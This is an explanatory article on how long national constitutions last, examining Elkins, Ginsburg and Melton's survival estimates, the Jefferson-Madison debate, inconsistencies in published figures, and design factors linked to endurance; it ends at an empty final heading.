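# How long national constitutions last: the estimates of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton

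## What did the authors count as a constitution, and as its death?

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimate that half of the written constitutions that independent states have adopted since 1789 last no longer than 19 years. They define a written constitution as the formal document or set of documents that a state treats as its highest law. The estimate is therefore about texts, and it depends on which texts they included and which events they counted as the end of one.

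Zachary Elkins, a political scientist now at the University of Texas, and Tom Ginsburg, a law professor now at the University of Chicago, were colleagues at the University of Illinois in 2005 when they designed the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of national constitutions and changes to them. James Melton, who worked on it from the start as a graduate student, became a principal investigator in 2006, according to the page *Comparative Constitutions Project* by the Cline Center, the Illinois research centre that supports the work. The team compiled a chronology of constitutional events, collected the texts, and coded what each text provides for. The coding questionnaire had 667 questions when the American Bar Foundation (2013) described it.

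The Comparative Constitutions Project released version 6.0 of its chronology in April 2026. It covers events through 2025, according to the announcement, *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*, and adds four new constitutions (in Tunisia, Gabon, Togo and Guinea), a suspension and an interim charter in Syria, and 74 amendments. The book is based on much earlier data. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2007), a working paper that preceded the book, sets out the method in full, with a count that ends in 2006.

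The authors had a practical reason for asking how long constitutions last. Scholars often testify before assemblies that are drafting constitutions, but Elkins and colleagues observed in 2007 that these scholars did not always have systematic evidence about the consequences of different choices. The question of how long a constitution should last is much older than their research.

### Jefferson's 19 years and Madison's reply

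On 6 September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to James Madison asking whether one generation has a right to bind the next. He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce without owning it. From this he argued that a man's claim on his land ends when he dies, so the man cannot load the land with debts that his successors must pay. A society has only the sum of its members' rights, so it cannot do this either.

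Because generations overlap, Jefferson had to choose a date at which a society's consent runs out. He chose the point at which half of the adults living at the time of a decision would be dead, and calculated it from a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. In a society with 23,994 births a year and deaths at the ages given in Buffon's table, 348,417 people are over 21 at any moment. Half of them will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. He was mainly concerned with public debt, but he extended the argument to constitutions and ordinary laws. He held that these "naturally" expire after 19 years and that enforcing one for longer is an act of force.

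Jefferson anticipated the objection that a living generation can always repeal laws it dislikes. He wrote that this would be enough if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, but that no form of government allows this. Representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them. He therefore thought a law that expires by itself was easier to manage than one that must be repealed. In 1816, in *Jefferson letter to Kercheval*, he kept the 19 years but asked only that a constitution provide for its own revision at such intervals.

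In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied on 4 February 1790 with mostly practical objections. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, which he thought even the most rational government needed. Periodic revision would also create new factions. If a government expired on a fixed date unless it was renewed, the renewal might not happen, and the country would have no government. He also disagreed in principle about debts, because the dead leave improvements to the living, and a debt taken on to repel a conquest benefits people not yet born.

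Madison's solution was tacit assent, the idea that people who do not object to an established constitution may be taken to accept it. He added that Jefferson could hardly do without this idea, because majority rule also rests on an agreement that newcomers never signed. Without tacit assent, each person coming of age would have to consent expressly before any majority could bind them. Still, Madison admired Jefferson's principle and said he would gladly see the United States adopt it as a curb on unjust burdens, though he had little hope of that.

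Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *Introduction*, open their book by contrasting the two men's countries. The American constitution is still in force, while the French constitution of 1791 lasted a little over a year and fourteen more followed it.

Elkins and colleagues lean towards Madison. In 2007 they argued that endurance usually helps a democracy, because institutions need time to take root under stable rules. Mexico's constitution of 1917 did not match the country's politics until the 1940s, and political competition came only with amendments in the 1990s. Citizens also need time to learn what a constitution forbids before they can act together against a ruler who breaks it. An old document can also become a symbol of national unity, which matters most where people disagree about whether they belong in one state.

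They weighed this against the harm to representation that had troubled Jefferson, the risk that a constitution outlives its usefulness and distorts politics, and the possibility that frequent rewriting would draw more citizens into public life. Their data showed only associations. Foreign direct investment averaged $1.54 billion a year under constitutions that lasted more than 17 years and $0.38 billion under shorter-lived ones. They were right not to infer a cause, since calm and prosperous countries may attract investors and keep their constitutions for the same reasons. France was one of the few stable democracies in their data that had periodically replaced their constitutions. They ended by reserving judgment. The book's *Conclusion* (2009) is no firmer. It calls the link between endurance and goods such as wealth and democracy "decidedly qualified" and reports some real benefits from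 periodic replacement.

The same chapter calls Jefferson "uncannily prescient" because his figure of 19 years matches the book's estimate. The match is a coincidence. Jefferson used the death rates of eighteenth-century adults to draw a conclusion about what governments had a right to do, not to predict how long constitutions would last.

### Which documents qualify

To count constitutions at all, Elkins and colleagues needed a rule that would work for every state since 1789. They accepted a document, or a group of documents, if it met any one of these tests:

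- its name: the document is explicitly called the "Constitution", "Fundamental Law" or "Basic Law" of the country;
- its rank: it contains explicit provisions that make it the highest law, either by entrenching it (making it harder to change than ordinary law) or by limiting what later laws may do;
- its effect: it changes the basic pattern of authority by establishing or suspending an executive or a legislature.

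About 90 percent of the material in the 2007 sample qualified by name, so the other tests matter mainly for awkward cases. Israel has a series of Basic Laws instead of a single constitution. Parliament passes them by ordinary majority, so they fail the test of rank, and few of them alter the structure of government. The authors counted them because of their name. Saudi Arabia treats the Quran as its highest law and has no formal constitution, but the authors counted three royal decrees of 1992 solely because they set up the system of government, the provinces and a consultative assembly.

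Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton left the United Kingdom out in 2007, but the Comparative Constitutions Project's *The Constitutional Chronology* now lists a set of British statutes, following a definition by the Constitution Unit at University College London. The chronology starts in 1789, when the American constitution took effect, because earlier documents of similar standing, such as Magna Carta, are rare and only doubtfully constitutions. The project aims to cover independent states that have existed for at least five years, and it leaves out the constitutions of states or provinces within federations.

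All these rules identify a text, but a country's working constitution includes more than its text. Elkins and colleagues separate the "big C" Constitution, meaning the document, from the "little c" constitution, which includes electoral systems, court rulings and settled political practice. Much of what matters is in the second group. Only a third of the self-described constitutions in force when they wrote specified how legislators are chosen. The American Supreme Court has filled in the details of a vague eighteenth-century document without any explicit textual basis for its power of review, and Britain has practices that everyone accepts as constitutional although no one wrote them into law. The authors also excluded "organic laws", which set up institutions but are usually easier for legislatures to undo than a constitution.

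Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton limited their study to written texts because these can be counted. Public bodies adopt a document openly and on a known date, whereas nobody can say exactly where the wider constitution begins and ends. In their book's chapter *Conceptualizing Constitutions* (2009), they concede that the written text is sometimes incomplete or even misleading, but maintain that it often forms the core of the formal constitution. This choice is reasonable for a worldwide census, but a country's courts can transform its constitutional law without the census recording any event.

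### Birth, amendment and death

Under the 2007 rules, a constitution's life begins when a state promulgates a new, interim or reinstated constitution, and ends when another replaces it or the state formally suspends it. The unit is therefore a continuous period in force, which the authors call a constitutional system. An interim constitution counts as a full entry, and a constitution that a government suspends and later revives counts twice.

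Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton admit that this definition is formalistic. If a ruler ignores a constitution without formally setting it aside, it remains alive in their data, and they compare such a document to a patient on life support. Dating the deaths of ignored constitutions would have required them to judge the practical force of every text in every year since 1789. In an early draft, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2006), they said that they might one day have the data for such judgments and preferred the simpler definition in the meantime.

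For the years from 1789 to 2006 these rules gave 792 constitutional systems:

| Status in the 2007 census | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 518 | 65% |
| Formally suspended, and later replaced | 82 | 10% |
| Still in force | 192 | 24% |

The authors also found 1,677 amendments, about two for every constitution. The distinction between an amendment and a replacement therefore matters a great deal, because only a replacement counts as a constitution's death. They counted a change as an amendment, however large, if the people making it followed the constitution's own amending procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. Under this rule, the American constitution of 1789 replaced the Articles of Confederation, because the delegates in Philadelphia ignored both their mandate to revise the Articles and the required amending procedure.

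The procedure used to change a constitution does not always reflect how much its content changes. South Korea has had six republics, and each brought a complete overhaul of the constitution through the formal amendment process. Cases like this make constitutions look longer-lived than their contents are. Afghanistan made only minor changes to its document in 1990 but called the result a new constitution, and cases like that make constitutions look shorter-lived than their contents are.

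To defend the line between amendment and replacement, Elkins and colleagues compared texts before and after each kind of change on 92 coded attributes. A replacement correlated with its predecessor at 0.53, and a text that had gone through a year of amendments correlated with its earlier self at 0.98, where 1 would mean a perfect match. So a year's amendments usually leave a constitution almost as it was, while a replacement usually changes a lot. This is good evidence that the procedural rule works on average, though it doesn't resolve the Korean case. The 0.53 also shows that a fair amount of a constitution's content tends to survive in its replacement.

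When the authors could not establish how a change came about, they relied on what the historical texts called it, which can lead to amendments being counted as new constitutions. The 2007 paper counts 29 constitutions in the Dominican Republic since 1844, more than in any other country. Country Studies' *The System of Government* gives the same number for the period up to 1989 but calls it "somewhat deceiving", because the Dominicans promulgated a new constitution whenever they ratified an amendment, and most of the new texts made only minor changes. Many of these would seem to be amendments under the authors' own procedural rule. All 29 Dominican texts make up less than 4 percent of the census, so their effect on the worldwide figure is limited, but other countries may have done the same.

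### When the regime changes and the constitution does not

Regime change and constitutional replacement are related, but a count of one is not a reliable count of the other. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutional replacement with changes in Polity, a dataset that scores each country's political system every year from −10 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic). Countries whose scores varied more were also more likely to replace their constitutions, but the correlation was a moderate 0.54, with many exceptions.

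General Pinochet commissioned Chile's 1980 constitution to give the practices of his 1973 coup a legal basis. With significant amendments, it outlasted his dictatorship and became the basic law of a democracy. Colombia also went through several changes of regime under a single constitution. The Dominican Republic, by contrast, changed its constitution repeatedly while its government, in the authors' reading, remained authoritarian.

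The 2007 totals fit this mixed picture. About half of all replacements came into force within three years of a transition, which the authors defined as a move of three or more points on the Polity scale. Roughly half of the moves towards democracy had a replacement within three years, as did a third of the moves towards authoritarian rule.

New constitutions more often followed a political change than preceded it. In the 2006 draft, which used shifts of more than three points, Elkins and colleagues put the probability of a new constitution at 0.29 in the three years after a democratic shift and 0.20 in the three years before it. For authoritarian shifts, the figures were 0.25 and 0.13. The authors' explanation was that those who take power change how the country is run at once and write it down later.

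## How is the lifespan calculated, and why do several figures circulate?

By the end of 2006, 600 of the 792 constitutions in the 2007 census were no longer in force and 192 still were. Statisticians call those 192 cases censored because the data give only a minimum lifespan for each, such as 217 years for the American constitution and a year or two for the newest ones.

Elkins and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Simple averages would make constitutions look shorter-lived than they are. Averaging only the 600 that had ended leaves out the American constitution and every other one still in force. Averaging the ages of all 792 treats those still in force as if they had ended on the last day of 2006.

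### A survival curve for six invented constitutions

Suppose there have been six constitutions. Four ended, at ages 3, 8, 20 and 35, and the other two are still in force, at ages 12 and 60. The survival curve starts at 100 percent and drops only at the ages when a constitution ended. The new share at each drop is the previous share times the fraction of constitutions that lasted past that age, counting only those known to have reached it.

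| Age | Constitutions that reached it | Event | Fraction surviving | Share still alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | one dies | 5/6 | 83% |
| 8 | 5 | one dies | 4/5 | 67% |
| 12 | 4 | one is still in force, and its data end | no change | 67% |
| 20 | 3 | one dies | 2/3 | 44% |
| 35 | 2 | one dies | 1/2 | 22% |
| 60 | 1 | it is still in force, and its data end | no change | 22% |

The 12-year-old constitution counts as a survivor at ages 3 and 8, then leaves the calculation without counting as a death. The median lifespan is 20 years, the age at which the curve first falls to 50 percent or lower. The four dead constitutions alone have a median lifespan of 14 years and a mean of 16.5.

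The mean lifespan of all six is harder to calculate. It equals the area under the curve, because each year of age adds the share of constitutions still in force during that year. The area up to age 60 is 27.4 years, but the full mean must be higher, since 22 percent are still in force at that age and nobody knows when they will end. Researchers therefore often report the median, which doesn't depend on how long the longest-lived constitutions last.

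The method assumes that a constitution still in force faces the same later risks as others that reached its age. If recent constitutions are more fragile than older ones, the curve will overestimate how long they last.

Elkins and colleagues measured lifespans in whole years and dated the start and end of every constitution to 31 December. If a country had several constitutional events in one year, they counted only the last. This leaves out a handful of constitutions that began and ended within a single year, so the estimates are very slightly too long.

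### From 15 years to 19

Between 2006 and 2009, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton gave several different headline figures. Ginsburg, for example, gave the average age as 16 years in *Well Constituted Constitutions*, a 2007 University of Illinois news article.

| Source | Constitutions counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Elkins and colleagues, draft of October 2006 | 736 | mean 14.9 years, median 8 |
| University of Illinois, April 2007 | about 760 | average 16 years |
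| Elkins and colleagues, paper of July 2007 | 792 | mean 17 years; half dead by age 18 |
| The book, 2009 | 935 | median 19 years |

The growing census explains part of the change in the figures, but the larger differences come from mixing two methods of calculation. The median rose from 8 years to 18 in nine months, while the census grew by only 56 constitutions. The 18-year figure comes from a survival curve, whereas the 8-year figure is almost certainly the median of observed lifespans, with no allowance for how much longer constitutions still in force will last.

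The mean of 17 years is the most puzzling figure in the series and one of the most visible, because Elkins and colleagues gave it without the median in the abstract of another posted version of the paper. It is hard to read as the mean of the 2007 survival curve, which starts at 100 percent, reaches 50 percent at age 18 and stands at 19 percent at age 50. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is 13.5 years up to age 18 and 11 years from 18 to 50. That puts the mean at about 25 years, even before counting survival past age 50.

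A real survival curve usually sags below the straight lines, but a constant risk of death within each stretch would still give about 23 years. The constitutions that live past 50 then add more. If they died at 3 percent a year, the full mean would be about 30 years. (A later paragraph of the same paper puts the share alive at 50 at 25 percent instead of 19, which would make the mean higher still.)

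Elkins and colleagues state that their survival estimates account for constitutions still in force, which fits the median of 18 years. But the figure of 17 years looks like an average of observed lifespans, and the paper once calls it "our sample mean". The invented example shows the same pattern, where the constitutions that ended lasted 16.5 years on average, while the median from the curve is 20 and the mean is above 27.

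The book's figure of 19 years is also a median, although readers often repeat it as an average. The book's *Conclusion* encourages this by calling it the "predicted life expectancy" of constitutions, a term that normally means an average in demography.

Some of the publisher's copy for the book by Elkins and colleagues states that only half of constitutions live more than nine years, but the same blurb on the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Books* page has "nineteen". Nine could be an observed median, like the 8 years in the 2006 draft, but a misprint for "nineteen" is the simpler explanation. Nineteen fits the 2007 curve, on which half of constitutions die by age 18, and Elkins and colleagues use it in the book's conclusion.

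### Regions and periods

A single worldwide figure hides large differences between regions. The table lists the observed medians and means from the 2006 draft beside the means from the 2007 paper.

| Group | Median, 2006 | Mean, 2006 | Mean, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 6 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Latin America | 7 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Asia | 11 | 16.7 | 19 |
| Western Europe | 15 | 31.5 | 32 |
| OECD (mostly rich democracies) | 13 | 31.3 | 32 |
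| All countries | 8 | 14.9 | 17 |

The means for most groups barely changed between the two versions, which is another sign that the 2007 means are observed averages like those of 2006. In every row that has a median, it is well below the mean, because a few very old constitutions raise the mean. In 2007 Elkins and colleagues also estimated that about 7 percent of constitutions last less than two years, and that 15 percent of those in Latin America and Africa end in their first year.

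Elkins and colleagues also reported that constitutions lasted an average of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years since. In the draft, they had called the same two numbers medians. The numbers can't be medians of observed lifespans, because the median for the whole period would then fall between 12 and 21, and the draft puts it at 8.

If these figures are observed averages, part of the gap is built in, because a constitution adopted in 1991 could be no older than 15 when the data ended in 2006. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton say, however, that the figures allow for constitutions still in force. Their statistical model handles such cases properly and provides better evidence for the decline. With the other factors in the model held constant, a constitution adopted since 1945 had 1.72 times the risk of ending at any given age as one adopted before 1919. For constitutions adopted between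 1919 and 1944, the factor was 1.25, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

Newer constitutions count towards the survival curve only at the ages they had reached by 2006, so the curve depends more on older documents at later ages. If newer constitutions are more fragile, fewer than 19 percent of them will survive to age 50.

More recent data complicate the picture. Brian Christopher Jones (2025), a law lecturer at the University of Liverpool, used the Comparative Constitutions Project's timeline for *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, which covers three parts of the world:

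- Western Europe, the United States and Canada have had 95 constitutions, lasting a mean of 43 years.
- Latin America and the Caribbean have had 289, lasting a mean of 15.18 years.
- In Oceania the mean is 52.16 years, and Fiji is the only country there to have gone through several constitutions.

Jones worked with observed lifespans, so his figures do not update the 19-year median. They are also sensitive to single cases. He dates the British constitution from 1689, making it 336 years old. Excluding it would lower the Western mean from 43 years to about 40.

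His main finding is that constitution-writing in these regions has slowed since 1945. France's 13 pre-war constitutions lasted 12 years on average, and its two post-war ones have averaged 39.5. Spain's average rose from 12 years to 29. Denmark had four constitutions that averaged 26 years before its current one, now 72 years old. The current constitutions of all three countries are counted at their present age, so their full lifespans will be longer. Argentina is one exception, with its average falling from 37.5 years to 14.75.

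Jones's finding and the 2007 result can both be right. Jones did not analyse Africa, Asia, the Middle East or Eastern Europe, where many states became independent or changed their political systems after 1945. His data also run nearly two decades longer, and the surviving post-war constitutions have aged in that time. But his numbers are evidence against the claim that constitutions everywhere are becoming shorter-lived.

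### Do Haiti and the Dominican Republic distort the figure?

By the 2007 count, the Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions and Haiti 24, together 7 percent of the world total. A December 2009 blog post, *Book Review*, praises the book but objects that two small countries can affect the global average, and suggests repeating the calculations without them.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the 53 constitutions of Hispaniola's two countries affect the worldwide figure. If all 53 ended before age 18, which slightly overstates their effect, removing them would lower the share of constitutions that ended by that age from 50 percent to about 46 percent and raise the median by roughly two to four years. In Jones's data, the two countries' constitutions lasted about 7 years on average. Removing 53 lifespans of that length from the 2007 census would raise its mean of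 17 by less than a year. The objection is fair, but Hispaniola alone does not explain why the worldwide figure is so low.

The objection does point to a wider problem. Every figure so far is an average per constitution, so a country counts once for each constitution it has had. Ecuador has had 27 constitutions, by Jones's count, with an average life of about 7 years. Jamaica has had one, now 63 years old. The average over all 28 constitutions is 9 years, but the average of the two countries' averages is 35.

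Jones's article seems to mix the two methods. He gives Latin American and Caribbean constitutions a mean of 17.86 years before the war, 30.78 after it, and 15.18 for both periods combined. A mean over all constitutions can't be lower than the means for both periods. The two period figures are probably averages of country averages, which give Jamaica the same weight as Ecuador regardless of how many constitutions each has had.

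Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. The average per constitution describes the prospects of a newly adopted document, while the average per country describes what people in a typical country live through. Countries that replace their constitutions often weigh more heavily in the first average because they produce more of the documents. Elkins and colleagues switched from the first to the second in 2007 when they wrote that the average citizen outside North America and Western Europe should expect to see six or seven constitutions in her lifetime. A lifetime of 75 years divided by 12 years per constitution gives about six. But 12 years is roughly the average per constitution outside the rich countries, so someone living in a typical country would probably see fewer.

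### The risk of death at each age

The hazard rate is the chance that a constitution ends at a given age, if it has lasted that long. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton had no firm expectation about how this rate would change as a constitution aged. An older constitution may no longer suit its society, but it may also have gained prestige and become part of national life.

The estimated ages at which constitutions are most likely to die changed from version to version. In the 2006 draft, Elkins and colleagues found that the risk peaked in the early forties and again at about 140, though they warned that very few constitutions had lived past 100. In 2007 the two peaks were near ages 10 and 35, and the risk did not clearly ease until almost 50. In the book there was one peak, at age 15. A passage from the book, which Elkins quoted in the I-CONnect blog post *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009),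 puts the risk at roughly 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions at that peak and 20 per 1,000 by age 50. The passage compares this with divorce among Norwegian couples who married in 1980, which peaked at 22 per 1,000 after six years.

Peaks that move this much between versions are weak evidence that any particular age is dangerous. The pattern of high risk in the first few decades and lower risk afterwards is more dependable, so in 2007 the authors chose a statistical model with a declining hazard. The decline does not prove that age itself protects a constitution, because fragile constitutions die early and those that remain at 50 would be a sturdier group even if none had become safer.

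The book's hazard figures also do not fit its median. If the risk never rises above 27 per 1,000 a year, at least half of constitutions must last 25.7 years (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.027). A median of 19 years requires an average risk of about 36 per 1,000 a year over those 19 years.

The most likely explanation is that the book's curve comes from a model that holds other factors constant. Elkins does not name these factors in his post, but *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009), the chapter he quotes, controls for a country's circumstances to isolate the effect of a constitution's design. A curve from such a model often describes a constitution with average characteristics, whose risk can be well below the average risk of all constitutions. Suppose half of all constitutions face a yearly risk of 10 per 1,000 and the other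 half 60 per 1,000. The average risk is 35 per 1,000, but in a model where each characteristic multiplies the risk, a constitution with characteristics halfway between the two groups has a risk of about 24 per 1,000. If the book's curve is of this kind, its figure of 27 per 1,000 does not measure the overall death rate of constitutions.

The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports a count by Ginsburg and Melton in which only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached 100 years. That is 1.6 percent, but most of the 900 were enacted less than a century before the count. In the 2006 draft, a quarter of all constitutional events took place by 1923. If the 900 constitutions were spread over time in the same way, about 225 were enacted early enough to have reached 100 by roughly the time of the count, and 14 out of 225 is about 6 percent.

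## Why do some constitutions outlast others?

Elkins and colleagues argued in 2007 that most constitutions end because a president or other chief executive wants to do something the constitution forbids, such as staying in office past a term limit. The executive weighs the power they would likely gain by breaking the limit against the resistance they might face.

Wars, coups and economic crises increase what leaders can gain by setting aside a constitution. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court during the American Civil War, and Indira Gandhi suspended India's elections during her emergency rule of 1975–77. A crisis can also bring to power a new leader with less respect for the existing limits.

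Executives who decide to exceed their powers can do it lawfully, by getting the constitution amended or reinterpreted, in which case it survives, or they can suspend or replace it. The authors therefore expected a constitution to be better protected if others are likely to enforce it and if it is easy to change lawfully. Easy change doesn't necessarily protect the constitution's limits, though, because it may also tempt executives to exceed them.

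### Term limits in Brazil and Mexico

Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power and more time in office. The 1934 constitution was only three years old, and Elkins and colleagues think few people were ready to defend it. Mexico's 1917 constitution limits presidents to one term, and no president has successfully challenged that limit. The authors attribute this to the constitution's great legitimacy, which grew after President Lázaro Cárdenas fulfilled many of its promises in the 1930s.

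Other Latin American presidents have changed their term limits lawfully. Amending Brazil's 1988 constitution requires only two consecutive votes of three-fifths of the legislators, and one such amendment let the president run again. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through hostile legislatures, so they oversaw new constitutions, in 1993 and 1999, that extended the presidential term.

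These cases illustrate the theory but test it only weakly. Part of the evidence that Mexico's constitution was legitimate is that presidents obeyed it. One party also governed Mexico for seven decades, and its ambitious politicians had their own reasons to make each president leave on time.

### How a written text helps people resist

No outside power can enforce a constitution against a government the way a court can enforce a contract between two companies. Elkins and colleagues doubt that judges can do it alone. Enforcement depends on citizens or, more probably, on elites, and each of them has to guess what the others will do, because anyone who resists alone will suffer without achieving anything.

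Suppose resisting is worth 3 to each person if the others resist too and 0 if they don't. Staying quiet is worth 2 if the others resist and 1 if they don't. Someone who puts the chance of the others resisting at *p* expects 3*p* from resisting and 1 + *p* from staying quiet, so resisting is better only if *p* is above one half.

A written constitution can make people more likely to resist a violation together. If it limits presidents to one term, everyone can recognise a second term as a violation and knows that others recognise it too. A president who expects widespread resistance may never attempt a second term. Political scientists call a constitution self-enforcing when the expectation of resistance deters violations.

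The authors describe the citizens' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. But their argument depends on a different game, because a constitution's text can help only if people would be willing to resist once they expected enough others to join them. If staying quiet while others resist were worth 4 in the example, staying quiet would always be better, and no text could change that.

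### Inclusion, flexibility and specificity

In their 2009 book, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton extended the theory from executives to everyone with a stake in the constitution. They call this a theory of renegotiation in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), because it treats a constitution as a bargain that the parties can reopen. The American law professor Lawrence Friedman (2014) explains in *The Endurance of State Constitutions* that whether parties keep to the bargain depends on whether they would do better under other terms, what they expect to suffer for breaking it, and how easily they can adjust it. The 2009 book identifies three design features that help constitutions last.

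Inclusion is the extent to which different groups take part in writing, approving and maintaining the constitution. People who took part are more likely to know what it says and to want to keep it. Brazil's convention of 1987–88 accepted proposals from ordinary citizens. In 2007, Burma's military government was using hand-picked writers and had shut out the party that won 80 percent of the seats at the last election. The book's estimates of life expectancy range from 14 years for the least inclusive constitutions to 69 years for the most inclusive.

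Flexibility is a constitution's capacity to adapt through formal amendment or court rulings. It lets new groups change the bargain without abandoning it. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton think a constitution can be too flexible, because one that is as easy to change as an ordinary law no longer sets stable limits on politics.

Specificity means covering many topics in detail. Many lawyers believe that a short framework lasts longer because later generations can fill in the gaps. Friedman gives the book's three reasons for thinking the opposite:

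- Drafters who work through the details can find and settle disputes that would otherwise surface later.
- Detailed bargaining is costly, so the parties are less willing to throw the result away.
- Groups whose interests appear in the text have a reason to keep it up to date.

Details can also become obsolete. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs.

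By these standards the American constitution should have failed long ago. A small elite wrote it, it is vague, and an amendment needs ratification by three-quarters of the states. Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 although she drank port, ate about two pounds of chocolate a week and was still smoking at 117. One possible explanation is that the courts have supplied the flexibility that the amending procedure lacks. The American case shows that the three features are not necessary for a long life, though a single exception doesn't refute a statistical pattern.

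Friedman applied the framework to New Hampshire in an essay he calls a thought experiment. The state's constitution of 1776, which the former colonial assembly adopted without a popular vote, had no amending procedure and lasted eight years. The constitution of 1784 is still in force. Voters in town meetings rejected several drafts before approving it, and it required a new convention every seven years. The contrast fits the theory, but the drafters of the 1776 constitution intended it to last only as long as the conflict with Britain, so its short life is weak evidence about its design.

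### The 2007 estimates

Elkins and colleagues tested the earlier version of the theory with a survival model. Their data covered 185 countries and had 12,454 observations, in effect one for each country and year. Of these, 571 were replacements, so the average risk that a constitution would be replaced was about 4.6 percent a year.

The declining-hazard model they chose was a Weibull model:

hazard rate at age *t* = λ × *p* × *t*^(*p*−1) × the hazard ratios that apply

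Here λ sets the general level of risk, and the risk falls as a constitution ages if *p* is below 1. Each hazard ratio multiplies the risk by the same factor at every age. The ranges below are approximate 95 percent intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Factor | Hazard ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 2.21 | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Each new constitution among neighbours in the past five years | 1.12 | 1.06 to 1.18 |
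| Each point of movement towards authoritarian rule | 1.09 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Ethnic heterogeneity, lowest to highest possible | 1.96 | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Constitutional review by a court | 0.57 | 0.4 to 0.75 |
| Length, shortest text to longest | 0.26 | 0.1 to 0.75 |

A coup would raise a yearly risk of 4.6 percent to about 10 percent, and the model applies this increase to the year of the coup and the two years after it. Ratios for repeated events multiply, so three new constitutions among a country's neighbours, each with a ratio of 1.12, raise its risk by a factor of about 1.4. This fits Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's suggestion that constitution-writing spreads across borders, as when Colombia's reform of 1990–91 helped inspire Chávez.

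Ethnic heterogeneity is the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. The ratio of 1.96 compares a chance of 0 with a chance of 1. The risk differs by a factor of 1.4 between a country at 0.25 and one at 0.75.

Constitutional review, the power of a court to judge whether laws comply with the constitution, goes with a 43 percent lower risk. The authors attribute this to courts' ability to reinterpret an old text to suit new conditions. Their variable records only whether the constitution provides for review, and some courts with this power rarely use it.

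Several results did not match the authors' predictions. Moves towards democracy had no clear effect. They expected an ordinary change of leader to endanger a constitution, but the ratio was 0.83. An index of domestic unrest has a ratio of 45, but that ratio compares no unrest with the highest level in the data, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 360.

The evidence on inclusion was also mixed. Constitutions written during or soon after a foreign occupation were no more likely to end than others, but according to Friedman, the book found them less stable. Constitutions approved by referendum or an elected convention tended to last longer in democracies but not under authoritarian rule. The authors found this intuitive because a dictator's referendum confers little legitimacy. However, the difference between regimes was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the authors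 advised caution about marginal results.

The amending procedure had the largest effect of any design feature. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compared constitutions that were one standard deviation easier to amend than average with those one standard deviation harder. In their model, the easily amended ones have a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, and the rigid ones 13 percent. In a model of this kind, the ratio of the two groups' risks of ending equals the ratio of the logarithms of their survival chances. That ratio is ln 0.13 / ln 0.70, or 5.7, so a rigid constitution faces almost six times the risk at every age.

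The comparison between flexible and rigid constitutions is more informative than either percentage by itself, and neither percentage is a forecast for actual constitutions. On the same assumptions, a constitution of average flexibility would have about a 43 percent chance of reaching age 50. That is well above the 19 percent on the 2007 survival curve, probably because the model again describes a constitution with average characteristics.

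### Does good design cause a long life?

In the book, Elkins and colleagues describe the effect of design as almost as dramatic as that of motorcycle helmets, which reduce rider deaths by 39 percent. The comparison is valid only if design itself protects a constitution, but countries with good prospects may instead choose different designs.

The amendment result is especially open to this objection because of how Elkins and colleagues measured ease of amendment in 2007. They estimated how often countries amended their constitutions under each kind of procedure, holding other conditions constant, and used the predicted rate as their measure. They could not just count amendments because the conditions that lead to amendments can also lead to replacements.

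This deals with only part of the problem, because respect for law could produce much of the association between easy amendment and long life even if the amending rules had no effect. Suppose countries whose leaders respect legal procedure tend to favour certain amending rules. Those countries will make their changes by amendment, so the model will rate their rules as easy. Their constitutions will also last longer, because only a change made outside the amending procedure counts as a death.

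The estimates are also less precise than they look. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton did not adjust their standard errors to account for a measure estimated in a separate step, though they acknowledged that this called for an adjustment. They filled gaps in the data with the average for the year, which they warned makes the standard errors too small. They had texts for 652 of the 792 constitutions, so information on design was missing for many of the others.

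Ran Hirschl (2010), in *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law*, calls the evidence on design a major contribution but finds that Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton examined a country's circumstances less carefully than the design features they could count. He adds that circumstances influence design, since drafters in an ethnically divided country are more likely to address those divisions. Including ethnic heterogeneity in the model partly separates the effects of design from those of circumstances, but the model leaves out trust between parties and traditions of obeying courts.

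Some of these influences may be very old, so Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015), in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, added geography, diversity and historical legacies to the book's model. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton treat a country's constitutional history as a risk factor, because countries whose earlier constitutions lasted tend to keep their later ones.

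### Amending rules or political culture?

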